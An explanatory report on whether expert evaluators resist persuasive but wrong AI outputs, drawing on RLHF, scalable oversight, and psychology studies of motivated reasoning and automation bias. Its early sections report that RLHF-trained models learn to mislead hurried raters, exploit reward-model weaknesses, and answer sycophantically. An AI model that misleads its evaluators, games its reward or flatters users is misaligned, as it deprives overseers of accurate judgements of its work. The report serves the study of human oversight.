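# Does Expertise Protect Human Evaluators from Persuasive AI Outputs?

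## Who evaluates AI outputs and what it means to be persuaded

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on people to judge which outputs are good. An evaluator is a person whose judgement of an AI output helps train, test or approve a system. Evaluators include raters, who score answers or pick the better of two, and judges, who decide between AI systems that argue for different answers. Developers increasingly choose evaluators for their professional skill, assuming that a doctor or a lawyer will not believe a well-written but wrong answer. Psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether that assumption holds. The disagreement matters because training can copy an evaluator's mistakes into the model.

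### How human judgement enters training

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then usually train it on good answers written by people. They refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, the developer merges the rankings when more than one person has ranked the same output. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

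Raters compare answers because comparing is easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. A rater who follows South African politics knows that Zuma left office in 2018. A rater who does not may still choose the correct answer, but because of its length and tone.

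Many reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a hidden score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Scores one point apart imply that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and scores two points apart imply 88%. Training finds the scores that best explain the raters' choices, without taking into account whether the answers are true. If raters pick a polished wrong answer over a plain right one in 73% of comparisons, the reward model will score the wrong answer about one point higher, and reinforcement learning will push the language model towards more answers like it. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language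 model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits how much the language model changes, but it doesn't redirect the model towards correct answers.

There is a gap between what is correct and what people approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further gap between what people approve and what the reward model predicts they will approve. People short of time miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering, and the reward model's predictions inherit these weaknesses.

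### Why developers turn to experts

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer by comparing it to a known result or running the code. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training medical models, contrasts this with open-ended medical questions, which have no comparably easy check and for which criteria written by physicians are well grounded but expensive. A legal memo or a treatment plan needs a reader who can tell whether it is right.

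Not every rating task needs such a reader. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the developer's own preferences to new cases, supply evidence, or represent the public with some authority of their own. Credentials matter most when raters supply evidence about a fact. If the aim is to learn what the public finds offensive, a representative sample will do better than a panel of professors.

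The market for factual judgement has grown large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Experts test models as well as train them. To build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations. Graders from the same occupations then compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by humans, and spent over an hour on each comparison. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. Grading is likely to take longer in future. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark built on freelance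 projects, could rely on fairly quick grading because AI work then often contained glaring errors, but it expected grading to slow down as the work improved.

Developers use rubrics to make this costly attention go further. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a medical version in which a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench's grading data, which hold 60,896 individual judgements. Even if they agreed, they could be wrong, because evaluators can make correlated errors, meaning errors on the same cases.

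Rubrics can also supply the reward in training, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how this extends reinforcement learning to fields where outputs can't be checked automatically. In the scheme of *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts grade a fixed batch of outputs once, the developers turn the grades into weighted criteria, and a language model applies those criteria from then on. A developer can trace a low score to a particular criterion and fix it, which is an advantage over an opaque reward model. But a criterion that rewards the wrong thing will do so throughout training, when the experts are no longer grading outputs.

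Where no automatic check exists, researchers also commonly treat the verdict of experts working without a time limit as the truth and measure everyone else against it. If a persuasive output can mislead those experts, the standard may contain the same errors it is meant to detect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels among the remedies for raters who prefer fluent wrong answers, along with fact-checking and retrieval of sources, but how well expert labels work is an empirical question.

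### Overseeing systems that know more than the evaluator

Even a good expert may eventually face outputs they can't check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. The general idea, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

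In debate, the best-known proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks which one to reward. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. A judge who could never have found an error alone might recognise it once someone points to it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on the method. One of its assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people actually decide. Evaluators therefore get help finding errors, but debate still depends on their judgement.

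In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. In the standard design, the experimenters assign the system the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers is right only half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that real evaluators instead face a model that picks its own answer and is usually right. Researchers call this open consultancy. Deference looks sensible here, since a judge who defers gets most cases right without evaluating anything. How well expert and lay judges do in these designs depends a good deal on what the debaters know that the judges do not.

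### What "expertise" covers

Writers on this subject use "expert" for at least four abilities, and a person may have any of them without the others.

Domain expertise is trained knowledge of the subject an output is about. A cardiologist has it when evaluating an answer about heart failure, but not one about contract law.

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use quantitative information, and psychologists often measure it alongside general reasoning ability. A highly numerate person with no medical training can work out from a table whether a treatment helped. Much of the psychological evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from persuasion concerns numeracy, so applying it to cardiologists requires assuming that medical expertise has a similar effect.

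Skill at judging arguments is the ability to tell whether a case is coherent. An experienced editor or a competition debate judge may have this skill even on topics they have never studied. The UK AISI agenda notes that people can gauge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. These cues carry some information when the expert is human, but a language model trained on approval can learn to produce them whether or not it is right.

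Knowledge of AI means knowing how models work and where they fail. It is the easiest of the four to teach, but it does not guarantee protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Those who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

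### Biases in the evaluator and flattery in the model

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. For example, a rater who supports the death penalty might compare two AI summaries of research on deterrence, accept the one that supports their view after one reading, and check the other line by line for flaws. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* treats this combination of easy acceptance and strict scrutiny as central to motivated reasoning. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the reasoner is protecting a belief held by a group they identify with. Motivated numeracy is the claim that more numerate people show more of this bias when they read contested data.

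Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. A programmer who suspects a memory leak may read a model's explanation of a crash, find two sentences that fit a leak, and stop there, even if they don't care whether a leak is the cause. *Motivated explanation* argues that people can show the same tendency towards a hypothesis they are merely considering: they look first for reasons in its favour, and if they find good ones, they may never look for reasons against it.

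Relying on prior belief is not always an error. *Reasoning about climate change* argues that when a source may be unreliable, it can be rational to doubt a claim that contradicts most of what one knows. A pharmacist who rejects a surprising dose because it clashes with long experience is doing what the developer pays for. But relying on experience misleads the pharmacist when the surprising dose is correct, or when a wrong dose matches an outdated habit. This is a large part of why the effect of expertise is hard to predict.

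Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with too little checking. Sánchez reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that readers are susceptible to automation bias but does not estimate how often they err in ordinary practice.

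Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to say what the person it is answering will like or agree with. For example, if a lawyer mentions in passing that a clause looks unenforceable, a sycophantic model might argue that it is, even though it would have defended the clause if the lawyer had leaned the other way. Evaluators' biases and models' sycophancy can reinforce each other. If raters favour agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, which gives later raters more agreeable answers to favour.

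### Measuring vulnerability

An output persuades an evaluator when its argument or presentation changes the verdict the evaluator would otherwise have given. This is often good, since a clear explanation should lead evaluators to approve a right answer. Measuring vulnerability therefore requires both the wrong-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs an evaluator approves, and the right-acceptance rate, which is the share of right outputs the evaluator approves. The effect of persuasion is the change in each rate between comparable outputs with and without the persuasive element.

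Wen and colleagues measured the first of these, which they called the false positive rate. Their raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the raters approved 41.0% of the answers from before RLHF and 65.1% of those from after. Most of the raters were teachers, writers, editors or students, so they were practised readers, but they had very little time for a passage of that length.

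Some published rates cover all cases, including those where the AI advice was sound. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave a first estimate and then saw AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. A wrong-acceptance rate would be higher because it would count only the assessments where the advice was wrong.

A rise in wrong acceptance can come about in two ways, and signal detection theory, a framework for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates them. It supposes that each output leaves the evaluator with an impression of how correct it seems, and that the evaluator approves whatever passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the typical impression left by right outputs and by wrong ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. Zero is neutral and a negative value means a readiness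 to approve. With H for the right-acceptance rate and F for the wrong-acceptance rate,

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28.

An invented rater accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Here d' is 1.28 − (−0.52), which comes to 1.81 with unrounded values, and c is −0.38. When the same answers come with persuasive arguments, the rater accepts 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The table adds a second invented rater, who starts with the same rates and also ends up accepting 50% of wrong answers, but whose d' and c change differently.

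| Invented case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters, before persuasion | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Rater who becomes readier to say yes | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Rater who loses the ability to tell | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |

The rater in the middle row can still tell right from wrong almost as well as before, but has become more willing to say yes. Even if d' had not changed, a rater who accepted 95% of right answers would have accepted about 44% of wrong ones. Stricter instructions might undo this shift, but they would do little for the rater in the bottom row, who needs better evidence or more knowledge.

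Overall accuracy can stay the same despite this change. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, the rater in the middle row gives 86 correct verdicts both before and after persuasion, but the number of wrong answers approved rises from 6 to 10. A lenient threshold can still be useful in some cases. The model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that a person gains by leaning towards acceptance when the AI is more accurate than they are. That suits someone who wants the best available answer, but an evaluator's job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

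Expertise may increase evaluators' sensitivity without changing their threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. In some conditions, participants also received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered the threshold for saying yes but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The result is only suggestive about professionals, because the participants were members of the public solving puzzles and the threshold was for saying the theme was present, not for accepting the AI's advice.

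Researchers hold three competing views of expert evaluators. Some think skilled reasoners use their skill to defend what they already believe, so an expert may approve a wrong answer that fits those beliefs as readily as a novice, or more so. Others think knowledge lets evaluators catch errors that outsiders cannot see, so the right experts will approve fewer wrong answers. A more pessimistic group accepts that expertise works against ordinary mistakes but expects it to fail against a model that is trying to persuade.

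## The view that skilled reasoners defend what they already believe

The case for doubting expert evaluators comes mainly from research on political disagreement. Americans disagree about whether people are warming the planet and whether gun laws reduce crime, even though everyone has access to the evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. The science comprehension thesis is that people understand too little science and rely on quick intuition, so those who reason well should disagree less. According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, people understand enough but use their understanding to keep their beliefs in line with those of their groups. This predicts more disagreement among skilled reasoners, because they are better able to do this.

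### Why a good reasoner might reason this way

Kahan and his co-authors start from people's incentives. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so the voter loses nothing by being wrong but can lose a lot by disagreeing with friends and colleagues. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Their co-workers might well shun them, so each is better off believing what their colleagues believe, even if the results are bad when a whole country reasons this way.

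Intelligence does not change these incentives. Anyone can learn their side's position on guns, but a person who is good with evidence can also find data that support it and possible flaws in data that don't. On this account, a clever partisan who misreads a study is reasoning competently towards a goal other than accuracy.

Kahan and colleagues expect skilled reasoners to defend what they already believe only in unusual circumstances, because few factual questions become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections. On questions like that, the researchers expect skilled reasoners to reach better conclusions than other people.

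### The skin cream and the gun ban

The 2017 paper reports an online experiment with 1,111 American adults, who took a nine-question numeracy test and got 3.7 answers right on average. Some questions in such tests have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A high score therefore reflects a habit of checking first impressions as well as skill at arithmetic.

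Each participant saw a table of invented results and chose between two conclusions. For some, the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. For others, it showed in how many cities crime rose or fell with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Participants in one gun-control version saw the four counts below. The last two columns show the calculation they needed to make.

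| | Crime rose | Crime fell | All cities | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with the ban (75%) and in 107 of 128 without it (84%), so the data favour the ban. Rates are the fair comparison because many more cities had the ban. A quick look at the counts suggests that the ban raises crime, since crime rose in 223 cities with the ban and only 107 without it. Among cities with the ban, crime also rose in far more (223) than it fell in (75), which suggests the same.

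For the other gun-control version, the experimenters swapped the column headings. Crime now fell in 223 cities with the ban, which makes the ban look effective, but it rose in 25% of cities with the ban and only 16% of cities without it. The skin-cream versions used the same four numbers. Both shortcuts give the wrong answer in every version, so a person who relies on them does worse than one who guesses, as Yu and Opfer (2024) point out in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

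With the skin cream, numeracy helped people of all political views. Among participants in the top half of numeracy scores, 48% answered correctly. Among roughly the top tenth, who had at least seven of the nine numeracy questions right, 75% did. With the gun ban, only 57% of that top group answered correctly, and their success depended on whether the correct answer fit their political views.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to measure this dependence. They compared a person who scored seven on the numeracy test with one who scored three, separately for a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chance of a correct answer was for the person who scored seven, with 95% margins of error.

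| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people find the correct answer only when they would welcome it. People who would welcome the correct answer were more likely to find it than those who would not, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

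The proposed explanation is that people stop thinking once they see an answer that suits them. A liberal who sees the table of cities above notices that crime rose in 223 cities with the ban. This is unwelcome, so the liberal looks again and, if numerate, calculates the rates and finds that the ban did well. A conservative who sees the same table finds what they expected and stops, so their numeracy makes no difference. With the headings swapped, the liberal stops early and the numerate conservative calculates. Less numerate people did worse than numerate ones even when the correct answer suited them, which would not have happened if partisans had just ticked the answer their side prefers.

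The more numerate participants were more polarised but not less accurate. When the correct answer was unwelcome, their skill gave them no clear advantage and did no measurable harm. If the misleading first impression stands for a wrong AI answer, numerate people would accept a disagreeable wrong answer much less often than other people, but an agreeable one about as often. The experiment supports the claim that skill fails to protect people from agreeable errors, but not the stronger claim that it makes them more likely to accept such errors.

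The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, the working-paper version of the study, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues calculated that the sample was large enough to detect even small effects. But this effect is a difference between two gaps, which is harder to estimate than a simple correlation. Polarisation was 20 points greater among the more numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points, and later attempts to repeat the result have produced conflicting results.

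The researchers were surprised that participants, whatever their politics, were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that the ban raised crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected such bans not to work. This would be ordinary confirmation bias, not defense of a group's position. It may be the more relevant result for professionals, who have many expectations about their subject but seldom a group position to defend.

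### What surveys add

The experiment followed up a pattern that Kahan and colleagues found in a 2012 survey of 1,540 American adults. They asked people to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, tested their basic scientific knowledge and numeracy, and grouped them by worldview. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference in private decisions, gave an average rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want less inequality and more collective provision, averaged 7.4.

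This gap was wider among people who scored well on science and numeracy. If ignorance explained it, it should have been narrower. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). These correlations are weak, and even the stronger one accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern. The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way. A survey can't show that reasoning skill caused the widening, so the researchers called for experiments.

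Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, checked whether the pattern extends beyond climate. They used answers from 2006 and 2010 to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Liberals and conservatives who had studied more science were further apart on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale went with lower odds of accepting that humans evolved. Among people who had taken science courses at both high school and college, the odds were a further 24% lower with each step.

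Education did not widen the gap on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Both were controversial, but neither had become a cause for one political or religious side. This fits the identity-protective account, which predicts that skill polarises people only on issues where their group has taken a position.

This pattern also fits other explanations. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that education may increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would make them take firmer positions without reasoning any better. They cite earlier research in which people who merely believed they knew a lot about science were also more polarised, which skill at building arguments cannot explain. Educated people may also know more about what their side thinks. The survey's nearest measure of domain expertise on climate was a short quiz about the polar regions. Quiz scores had no significant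 link with polarisation, but the climate analysis included only 141 people, too few to rule out a link.

### How knowledgeable people treat arguments they dislike

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) looked more closely at how people use their knowledge. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students took a 17-question test of political knowledge, with questions such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. The researchers then compared the top-scoring third with the bottom-scoring third.

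Students rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside and be fair. The most knowledgeable students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable showed no significant bias in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth, on gun control in the first experiment, they were as biased as the most knowledgeable.

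The computer recorded how long each student spent on an argument. Students in general took only a second or two longer over arguments they disagreed with, but those with more knowledge or stronger views took four to seven seconds longer. To find out how they used this time, Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to write down their thoughts. Arguments from the other side prompted many more thoughts than arguments from the students' own side, and nearly all of them were criticisms. Knowledgeable students wrote more, and their thoughts were more one-sided.

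In another task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. Knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. On average, a knowledgeable opponent of gun control opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Knowledgeable students' views also tended to become more extreme after they read a balanced set of arguments.

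Taber and Lodge call the greater bias of well-informed people the sophistication effect, and they attribute it to such people being able to think of more objections. This evidence is closer to the situation of expert evaluators than the numeracy results are, because the students' knowledge was about the subject of the arguments. But each group in these comparisons had only about 20 students. The arguments also had no right answer, so a student who found the other side's arguments weak may have been correct. The experiments can therefore show partiality, but they can't show error or produce a wrong-acceptance rate.

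### The bias blind spot

An expert who noticed their own bias could correct for it, perhaps by asking a colleague who disagrees. Psychologists have found that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several common biases to students and asked how prone the students themselves and other people were to each. Students who scored higher on measures of ability and reflective thinking tended to have larger blind spots. Of the 28 correlations between these measures and the blind spots in a sample of 482, 24 were positive and 17 were statistically significant.

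This result doesn't prove that clever people are more biased, though people sometimes cite it that way. In most research, people of higher ability show the classic biases less than everyone else, or to the same degree. Among these students, higher scores were generally unrelated to performance on tests of the biases themselves, so the abler students had little basis for thinking themselves more immune.

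Research on myside bias, the habit of judging and producing arguments in favour of one's own position, points to a similar conclusion. Stanovich et al. (2013) concluded that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. That fits poorly with both of the theses that Kahan's group compared, since general ability seems neither to reduce the bias nor to increase it. If this is right, a developer who hires clever people as evaluators should expect little change in the bias.

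### From partisans to AI evaluators

None of these researchers studied people who rate AI answers, so applying their work to expert evaluators requires several assumptions, some much better supported than others.

Experts plainly have positions they could defend. A surgeon may have performed the same operation for twenty years, and an economist may have built a career on opposing minimum wages. It is less certain whether they defend these positions as partisans defend a view on guns. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites work by Lee and colleagues, who found that government officials held more accurate factual beliefs than ordinary citizens, yet followed their party more closely on some issues. Taber and Lodge remark that scientists, too, accept results that support their views at face value and pick apart results that don't. Peer review and blind experiments limit the damage,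 they add, but a rater working alone has neither.

Raters also have different incentives from voters. A rater's colleagues will probably never see the rating, so the social penalty in Kahan's argument is missing. But the participants in the gun-control experiment answered an online survey that their friends didn't see either, so people may defend their beliefs even when no one they know is watching. A developer can also pay raters for accuracy, while a voter gets no reward for being right about crime statistics. This premise therefore has partial support.

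The output must also concern something the expert cares about. Evaluators read much that doesn't, such as a routine tax calculation or a function that sorts a list. The survey results on nanotechnology and genetically modified food suggest that skill does not polarise people on matters they don't care about. If the view is right, it matters mainly for answers about disputed treatments, legal doctrines and policies.

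The psychological studies provide no evidence that a model can learn what its evaluators believe. In the gun-control experiment, for example, chance decided whether participants saw a table they would welcome. A model might infer a person's position from the conversation and answer sycophantically, but AI research would have to test that. It might also learn a position that many raters share, without knowing anything about the individual. As a hypothetical example, suppose raters from one school of thought prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one 80% of the time, and raters from a rival school do so 20% of the time. With equal numbers from each school, the wrong answer wins half its comparisons, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. If nine in ten raters belong to the first school, the wrong answer wins 74% of comparisons and scores about one point higher. Whether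 a model can learn its evaluators' beliefs this way therefore depends on who is in the rater pool.

The most distinctive premise is that experts supply justifications that the output lacks. A cardiologist might read a bare recommendation for a drug they favour, remember a trial that seems to support it, and approve the answer. A novice might have noticed that the answer gave no reasons. If this happens often, experts could approve more wrong answers than novices. The evidence for this premise is thin. Taber and Lodge found that knowledgeable students were readier than others to add supporting thoughts to arguments they liked, but the students put most of their effort into attacking arguments they disliked. The numerate partisans in Kahan's experiment appear to have stopped early, without building a defence of the wrong answer. Both results suggest that experts would overlook agreeable errors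 about as often as novices. They also suggest that experts may use their knowledge to find fault with a correct answer they dislike, which would lower their right-acceptance rate.

Finally, applying findings about numeracy or political knowledge to domain expertise is an extrapolation. The participants who looked at the table of cities had to work to find the error, so they could avoid finding it by stopping early. But a pharmacist may recognise a tenfold overdose at a glance, before any preference for the drug can affect the judgement.

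## The view that knowledge lets evaluators catch errors

A pharmacist can recognise a tenfold overdose at a glance because they have knowledge that a clever outsider lacks. Some researchers expect such knowledge to protect evaluators in general. A doctor can check a fluent but wrong treatment plan against what they know about the drug and the disease, whereas a novice has little to judge it by except the writing. If this view is right, domain experts should approve fewer wrong outputs than other people without rejecting more right ones, at least within their own field.

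### How knowledge changes what persuades people

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two ways a message can change someone's mind. People may think through the arguments, in which case strong arguments persuade them and weak ones don't. Or they may rely on cues that take little effort to notice, such as the length of the message or the standing of the speaker. People are more likely to think the arguments through if they are motivated and able to, and their ability depends partly on how much they know about the subject.

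In 1985, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler tested how knowledge affects persuasion, using messages about protecting the environment. They measured how much each participant could recall about the subject. People who could recall little tended to be swayed by a message's length, while people who could recall a lot paid more attention to the quality of its arguments.

If Wood's result carries over to AI outputs, raters who know the subject should be less swayed by the length and confident tone that hurried raters tend to reward. In signal detection terms, they should have higher sensitivity.

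But the model also allows careful thinking to be one-sided. A person whose knowledge mostly favours one position can easily find flaws in the arguments against it, as Taber and Lodge's politically knowledgeable students did. Persuasion research therefore explains how knowledge could protect an evaluator, but can't show whether professionals use it that way when they have a side to defend.

### Judges and lawyers on politically charged cases

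Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016) with 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. Kahan also led the gun-ban experiment, so much of the evidence on both sides comes from the same researcher.

Participants imagined they were judges and decided two cases. In one, a law banned people from leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. This difference is irrelevant to whether a water container is debris, but it affects which political side would welcome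 a ruling against the defendants.

Whether the defendants were aid workers or construction workers made a large difference to the public's rulings. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. Most judges and lawyers found no violation in either version, and their rulings did not follow their worldviews in this way.

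The other case involved a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family planning centre. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed them in the other. The table averages the two cases and shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when doing so suited their worldview, with 95% margins of error.

| Group | Effect of worldview on rulings |
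|---|---|
| Public | +22 (±6) |
| Law students | +12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | +2 (±14) |
| Judges | −5 (±12) |

The judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as the public when the researchers asked them about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. Their training seems to have kept them impartial only while they were doing legal work.

This separates domain expertise from general reasoning ability. Judges reason well by the usual measures. Kahan and colleagues cite a sample of about 250 state judges who averaged 1.23 on a test of how readily people check their first impressions, compared with about 0.65 for the public. If general reasoning ability made people more partisan on every task, the judges should have been more biased than the public in the two cases.

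The researchers attribute the result to pattern recognition. Training and practice give lawyers a stock of typical cases, and a new case reminds them of the ones it resembles. This draws their attention to the legally relevant features before they start to reason, and away from the defendants' politics. Chess masters similarly choose good moves mainly by recognising promising positions, and much less by calculating further ahead. Law students have a smaller stock of cases, so the account predicts that they will be partly protected. The students' result fits this prediction, but it is also statistically compatible with no bias or with as much bias as the public shows.

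The experiment provides limited evidence about AI evaluators. Its margins of error allow for a bias of up to 7 points among judges and 16 among lawyers. Both laws were ambiguously worded, so neither case had an indisputably correct answer. Judges with different politics agreed with each other, but this does not show that they can catch errors, because a whole profession can agree on a mistake. Participants only had to ignore an irrelevant detail, and nobody argued for the wrong conclusion. A persuasive AI output, however, may rest on a legal argument that is relevant but wrong.

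Experts also hold convictions about their own subject, which training may do less to neutralise. Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges tended to follow their political values when ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Their values did not affect whether they admitted evidence about deterrence. Only the constitutional question requires a value judgement. A rater choosing between two schools of legal interpretation, or two approaches to treating back pain, may be more like the judges ruling on the death penalty.

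### Doctors and the public with AI skin diagnoses

Medical evidence is closer to an evaluator's work, because there is usually a right answer and the advice comes from an AI system. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

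In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system diagnosed ten of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the diagnosis, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

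| What came with the AI's verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Press accounts round the figures in the bottom row to 13% and 21%. These figures combine the effects of the explanation and the verdict, and people who saw no explanation also followed the verdict. Compared with that group, the written explanation added 4.8 points to the gain when the AI was right and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong. These differences are the better estimate of how much the writing itself persuaded people. Xu and colleagues found that the extra loss was barely statistically significant.

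Written explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right, but an evaluator looking for its mistakes would do worse with written explanations than with any alternative.

The explanations seldom contained anything invented. More often, they described a feature that was only partly visible as a sign of cancer. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. This is a real warning sign for melanoma, so a layperson had no obvious reason to doubt it. Zewe's MIT news article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people without medical training found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

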